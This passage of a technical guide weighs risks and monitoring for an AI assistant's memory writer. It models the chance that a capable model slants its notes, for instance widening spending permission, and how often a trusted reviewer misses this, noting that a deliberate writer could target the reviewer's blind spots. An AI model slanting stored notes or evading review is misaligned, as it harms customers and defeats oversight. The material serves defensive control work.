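An assistant that writes notes at the end of a session is therefore a poor reviewer of them in the same conversation. The software should start a new conversation for the review and supply both the note and the transcript as documents. The transcript includes the booking that the traveller complained about, and the assistant may judge that booking more kindly if it appears as the assistant's own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues did not test memory notes or long sessions, but the precaution requires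 only a change in how the software calls the model.

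## A worked choice for one assistant, and the checks after launch

Suppose the travel company can have its assistant's memory written by the small writer alone, the capable writer alone, or the two sharing the work. It can compare these options by estimating the harm each option's mistakes would cause. The numbers below are assumptions for an operator to replace with its own.

### The cost of each option

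In 1,000 sessions, customers mention about 20,000 facts worth keeping, or 20 per session. The company's writer swap suggests that the small writer misses 12% of them and the capable writer 7%, so the small writer misses 1,000 more. Most of those facts never come up again, but if 2% do, the small writer causes 20 extra mistakes, such as booking a steakhouse for a vegetarian. Each mistake counts as one unit of harm.

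The capable writer avoids these 20 units, but it may have a disposition that slants what it stores, for example by turning permission for one booking into permission for all of them. Let $p$ be the chance that it has such a disposition. The company puts the harm in that case at 10,000 units, because a slanted note can affect every later session that loads it.

Sharing the work costs 8 units, of which 5 are for facts that still go missing and 3 for the effort of review. If the review lets 40% of the harm through, sharing costs a further $4{,}000p$. The expected costs are then

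$$C_{\text{small}} = 20, \qquad C_{\text{capable}} = 10{,}000p, \qquad C_{\text{shared}} = 8 + 4{,}000p.$$

The capable writer alone is the best choice when $10{,}000p < 8 + 4{,}000p$, which means $p$ is below about 0.13%. Above that, sharing is best as long as $8 + 4{,}000p < 20$, which means $p$ is below 0.3%. Above 0.3%, the small writer is best.

If a better review lets only 10% of the harm through, sharing costs $8 + 1{,}000p$ and is the best option from about 0.09% to 1.2%. That range is more than six times as wide. The table gives the expected cost in units for three values of $p$:

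| Option | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.2% | $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small writer alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Capable writer alone | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Shared, 40% gets through | 12 | 16 | 48 |
| Shared, 10% gets through | 9 | 10 | 18 |

More generally, if the harm is $H$ and the review lets a share $q$ of it through, sharing is the best option when

$$\frac{8}{(1-q)H} < p < \frac{12}{qH}.$$

The range disappears once $q$ reaches 60%, which is a real possibility because the better of Fox and colleagues' two omission checks missed 63% of the flawed notes. A trusted model that only checks the capable model's draft might therefore not be worth using if the capable model leaves out complaints. Having the trusted model write the draft should work better, because its own entries stay in the store.

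### Choosing without knowing $p$

Nobody can estimate $p$ finely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. About 2,250 clean test notes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the model slants fewer than 0.13% of notes like those in the test. But they would not show that the chance of a hidden disposition is that low, because the model might slant notes only in situations the test left out.

Two careful assessors could easily put $p$ at 0.1% and 1%. With the weaker review, one would choose the capable writer alone and the other would choose the small writer, but with the better review both would have the two writers share the work. The company would therefore gain more from improving its review than from arguing about $p$.

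It could also reduce the harm a bad note can do. If the booking software always asks the customer before spending money, the harm might fall from 10,000 units to 500. Both break-even points would then rise twentyfold. With the weaker review, the capable writer alone is best below 2.7%, and sharing is best from there up to 6%. Even the more pessimistic assessor would then let the capable writer work alone.

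Another way is to reduce the harm from the small writer's omissions. In *Memory Tax* (2026), a different study from Peng's *MemoryTax*, three memory systems' accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 73–75% to 76–83% when they searched the original history as well as their notes. If such a search halved the harm from missed facts, that harm would be 10 units with the small writer and 5.5 with sharing, and the small writer would be the best choice from about 0.11% upward.

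*Memory Tax* also found that many memory systems did worse than plain search of the original history, though its benchmarks had many questions that suit search. The company should therefore test plain search, with no memory writer, as a fourth option. A model would have no notes to slant, but a search for hotels may not find a spending rule that the customer mentioned months ago.

### Harm to everyone at once

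When $p$ is 0.2%, the small writer and the capable writer both have an expected loss of 20 units. The small writer's loss comes from about 20 scattered mistakes. The capable writer has a 1 in 500 chance of slanting every customer's notes during the same months, which would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and otherwise it causes no loss.

Suppose the 10,000 units are 10 units for each of 1,000 customers. If every customer had a separate writer with an independent 0.2% chance of the fault, the standard deviation of the total would be

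$$10\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.998} \approx 14 \text{ units}.$$

With one writer for everyone, it is

$$10{,}000\sqrt{0.002 \times 0.998} \approx 447 \text{ units}.$$

The average is 20 in both cases. A company that could handle scattered complaints but not a thousand at once should count the common failure as worse than its average. If it counts that failure as three times as bad, the break-even points with the weaker review fall to about 0.04% and 0.1%. Giving the capable writer to 5% of customers for the first few months would also limit how many people a fault could affect before anyone noticed.

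### If the small writer has the same fault

So far we have assumed that the small writer has no risk of slanting its notes. This is generous, because in tests by Mao and colleagues the smallest models were among the most likely to store a user's dubious claim and then rely on it.

Let $r$ be the chance that the small model has the disposition if the capable one does. When both have it, the small model slants its own notes and also approves slanted notes from the capable model. The company then suffers the full harm whichever option it chose, which adds $10{,}000pr$ to the expected cost of each. Subtracting this from all three leaves the original comparison, with $p(1-r)$ in place of $p$.

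If $r$ is 50%, the break-even points with the weaker review double to 0.27% and 0.6%. If $r$ is 90%, as it might be when one model learned from the other's outputs, they rise to 1.3% and 3%. A small model closely related to the capable one gives little protection, so the company has less reason to accept its omissions.

An unrelated small model probably has a lower $r$, but it may have its own fault. A 0.1% chance of an equally harmful fault would add 10 units to its expected loss, 1.5 times as much as its extra omissions add.

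### A shopping assistant and an agent with wide permissions

A shopping assistant remembers sizes, tastes and budgets. The customer confirms every purchase and can return it, so a company might put the harm from a slanted writer at 200 units. With the other numbers unchanged and the weaker review, using the capable writer alone is best for $p$ up to 6.7%. Few assessors would put $p$ higher than that, so this company can choose mainly on quality and price. The exception is a slant that confirmation doesn't reveal, such as notes that steer every customer towards more expensive products, and the company's checks should look for that.

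For an agent that deploys code, deletes backups and moves money, suppose each missed fact that matters does ten times as much harm as before and a slanted writer does 1,000,000 units of harm. If the effort of review stays at 3 units, the expected loss is 200 units with the small writer, $53 + 400{,}000p$ with sharing and $1{,}000{,}000p$ with the capable writer. The capable writer alone is best only when $p$ is below about 0.009%, and the small writer is best when $p$ is above about 0.037%. But a loss of 200 units is also large, so an operator should not let the writer control the rules that matter most. OpenAI advises Codex users to put rules that must always apply in a project file or other documentation and to treat memories as a helpful addition. Anthropic lets developers attach a memory store as read-only, which prevents an agent that has read a malicious web page from writing to it.

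An honest but outdated note can cause serious harm here. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave nine models a choice between a safe and an unsafe action in situations such as approving a deployment or transferring up to $1 million. The memory store held an old rule, marked as revoked, that allowed the unsafe action, and a new rule that forbade it. Two systems, one of them with a setting that is off by default, still returned the old rule and ranked it above the new one. The models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

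Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because nothing in their context showed which rule was outdated. When software removed revoked records before the agent could read them, no agent took the unsafe action. Stronger models weren't reliably safer, and the highest and lowest rates both came from lighter models.

The filter works only if the memory system has detected that one rule replaced another. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text in nine scenarios, three of the five systems never marked the old rule as revoked. The other two did so in four and six scenarios. For an agent like this, an operator running the writer swap should weight missed updates much more heavily than other omissions.

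### Running costs

The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, both from November 2026, except Luna's, which comes from a September list by OpenAI. The last column assumes the writer reads 20,000 tokens per session and produces 1,000, including any reasoning.

| Memory writer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
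| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $200 |

Opus costs forty times as much as Haiku, but the difference is only about 10 cents per session. If the company pays $97.50 more to avoid 20 mistakes, it pays just under $5 for each. A wrong hotel booking costs more than that, so the travel company shouldn't choose based on price, though a shop whose assistant occasionally forgets a shoe size might.

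Splitting the work saves little on computing costs, because Opus still has to read every transcript even if Haiku writes the drafts and Opus only flags missed messages. The total for that arrangement is about $90.

Memory writing can usually wait, which makes it cheaper. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, and OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer can wait two hours and 40% off for eight. Anthropic doesn't apply its batch discount to Managed Agents sessions, and it bills dreams at standard rates. Haiku's price rises fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. An operator can avoid this by splitting a long session, but then the writer never processes the whole session at once.

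### Planted facts and rules

After launch, the company can script sessions for test customers. Each session mixes known facts and standing instructions into ordinary conversation, and some include a complaint or a false claim of success by the assistant. The company then inspects the notes and has the assistant make a booking from them. The check fails if the notes omit the complaint or record "ask me first" as a preference instead of an instruction, or if the assistant books an expensive room without asking.

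A writer that normally misses 12% of facts should miss about 24 of 200 planted ones. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 33, so a higher count suggests the writer has become worse. Standing instructions need a stricter limit, so the company should investigate every one that disappears.

The company should keep testing the same planted facts for months. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that as a model kept rewriting memory, the notes became more useful at first, then less useful, and sometimes worse than no memory. The same experiences produced very different memories under different update schedules, so the rewriting was at fault. In the company's tests, this failure would appear as a fact that is correct in the first week and wrong or missing by the eighth.

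The assistant can't do this check itself. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered entries in an agent's working memory during tasks it would otherwise have completed. The agent often noticed the change when the original search results were still in its context. After a reset removed them, it never recovered from the altered fact.

### A periodic writer swap

Every month, the company can give a second writer 200 recent sessions and a copy of the same store to start from, then compare the two writers' notes. Some differences are normal, but differences that mostly run in one direction are a sign of trouble. Suppose that in 15 sessions the regular writer leaves out a complaint that the second writer kept, and in 3 the reverse happens. If both writers were equally likely to drop a complaint, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

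The reader should also act on both sets of notes. If it asks for confirmation less often with the regular writer's notes, the company needs to find which notes cause the difference, and can do so by rerunning the same request with one note removed at a time to see when the action changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to detect such notes while an agent is running, by scoring how much each retrieved note contributes to a harmful change in behaviour. The paper argues that a note's content alone does not reveal whether it causes such a change.

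### The log of rejected entries

If the writers share the work, the software should record every entry the reviewer rejected, with the reason and the messages behind it. It should also record every message that the capable model pointed to and the trusted model ignored. A sudden rise in rejections may mean the writer has changed, and a fall to almost none may mean the reviewer now approves everything. Rejections that concentrate on one subject, such as spending permissions, suggest a slant.

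The company can test the reviewer by adding 50 slanted entries to its queue. If 5 get through, the best estimate of $q$ is 10%, though the true rate for entries like these could be from about 3% to 22%. A writer that slants its notes deliberately could get more through by choosing the kinds of entry that the reviewer misses most often, so the planted entries should include softened complaints as well as invented facts.

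The log also shows when the reviewer removes the wrong entry. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds outdated records. When two records conflicted, an early version used their order in the search results to decide which was older. On a store without dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older.

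### Restoring an earlier store

An operator that finds a slant needs the notes from before it began. Anthropic's platform keeps old versions of each memory for 30 days, and the most recent versions for longer. It has no restore command, so the operator has to retrieve the old text and write it back. If the operator takes two months to notice a slant, the clean versions may be gone unless it has exported them.

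Restoring entries one at a time can also leave the memory inconsistent, with a spending rule from May next to an August summary that contradicts it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. But restoring a snapshot discards the good notes written since, and it doesn't undo actions outside the memory, such as making a booking or sending an email.

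Deleting the bad notes is often not enough. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test in which one wrong label for a button appeared in three notes: an observation, a statement derived from it and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong label. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that deleted content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, and reappear later.

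Notes are much easier to repair when the original sessions are available. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, a model tried to repair another model's notes so that they worked as well for it as its own. Using only the existing notes, it never reached 90% of that performance in 48 cases. With the original history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of the model change. The company should therefore keep transcripts for as long as its privacy rules allow.

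It should also practise restoring the memory store. It can plant a false entry in a test account, let a few rounds of merging spread it, restore the store and then ask the assistant about the subject of that entry. The practice run fails if the false claim returns or if correct notes from the intervening weeks are missing.

### Qualifying the writer again

The company should repeat the qualification checklist whenever the writer, the assistant or the prompt changes. A new assistant matters even if the writer stays the same, because the new assistant may be related to the writer. A small change in the prompt's wording can matter too, especially if the writer is a small model.

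The result of one change doesn't predict the result of the next. In the upgrade study, Qwen did worse with Llama's notes than with its own, but Llama gained 9.9 points with Qwen's. When both models stored facts in a fixed format of subject, relation and value, changing the writer made almost no difference. The study used invented histories and two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these effect sizes may not carry over to current products.

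A failed upgrade may produce no error message. The assistant still starts and finds notes, but it forgets more or asks for confirmation less often. The model can also change without the operator doing anything, because some of OpenAI's model names are aliases that the company points to newer models as it releases them. The operator should therefore specify an exact version wherever possible. Before switching writers, the operator can run the new one on live sessions for a week and compare its notes with the old writer's, without loading the new notes into the assistant.
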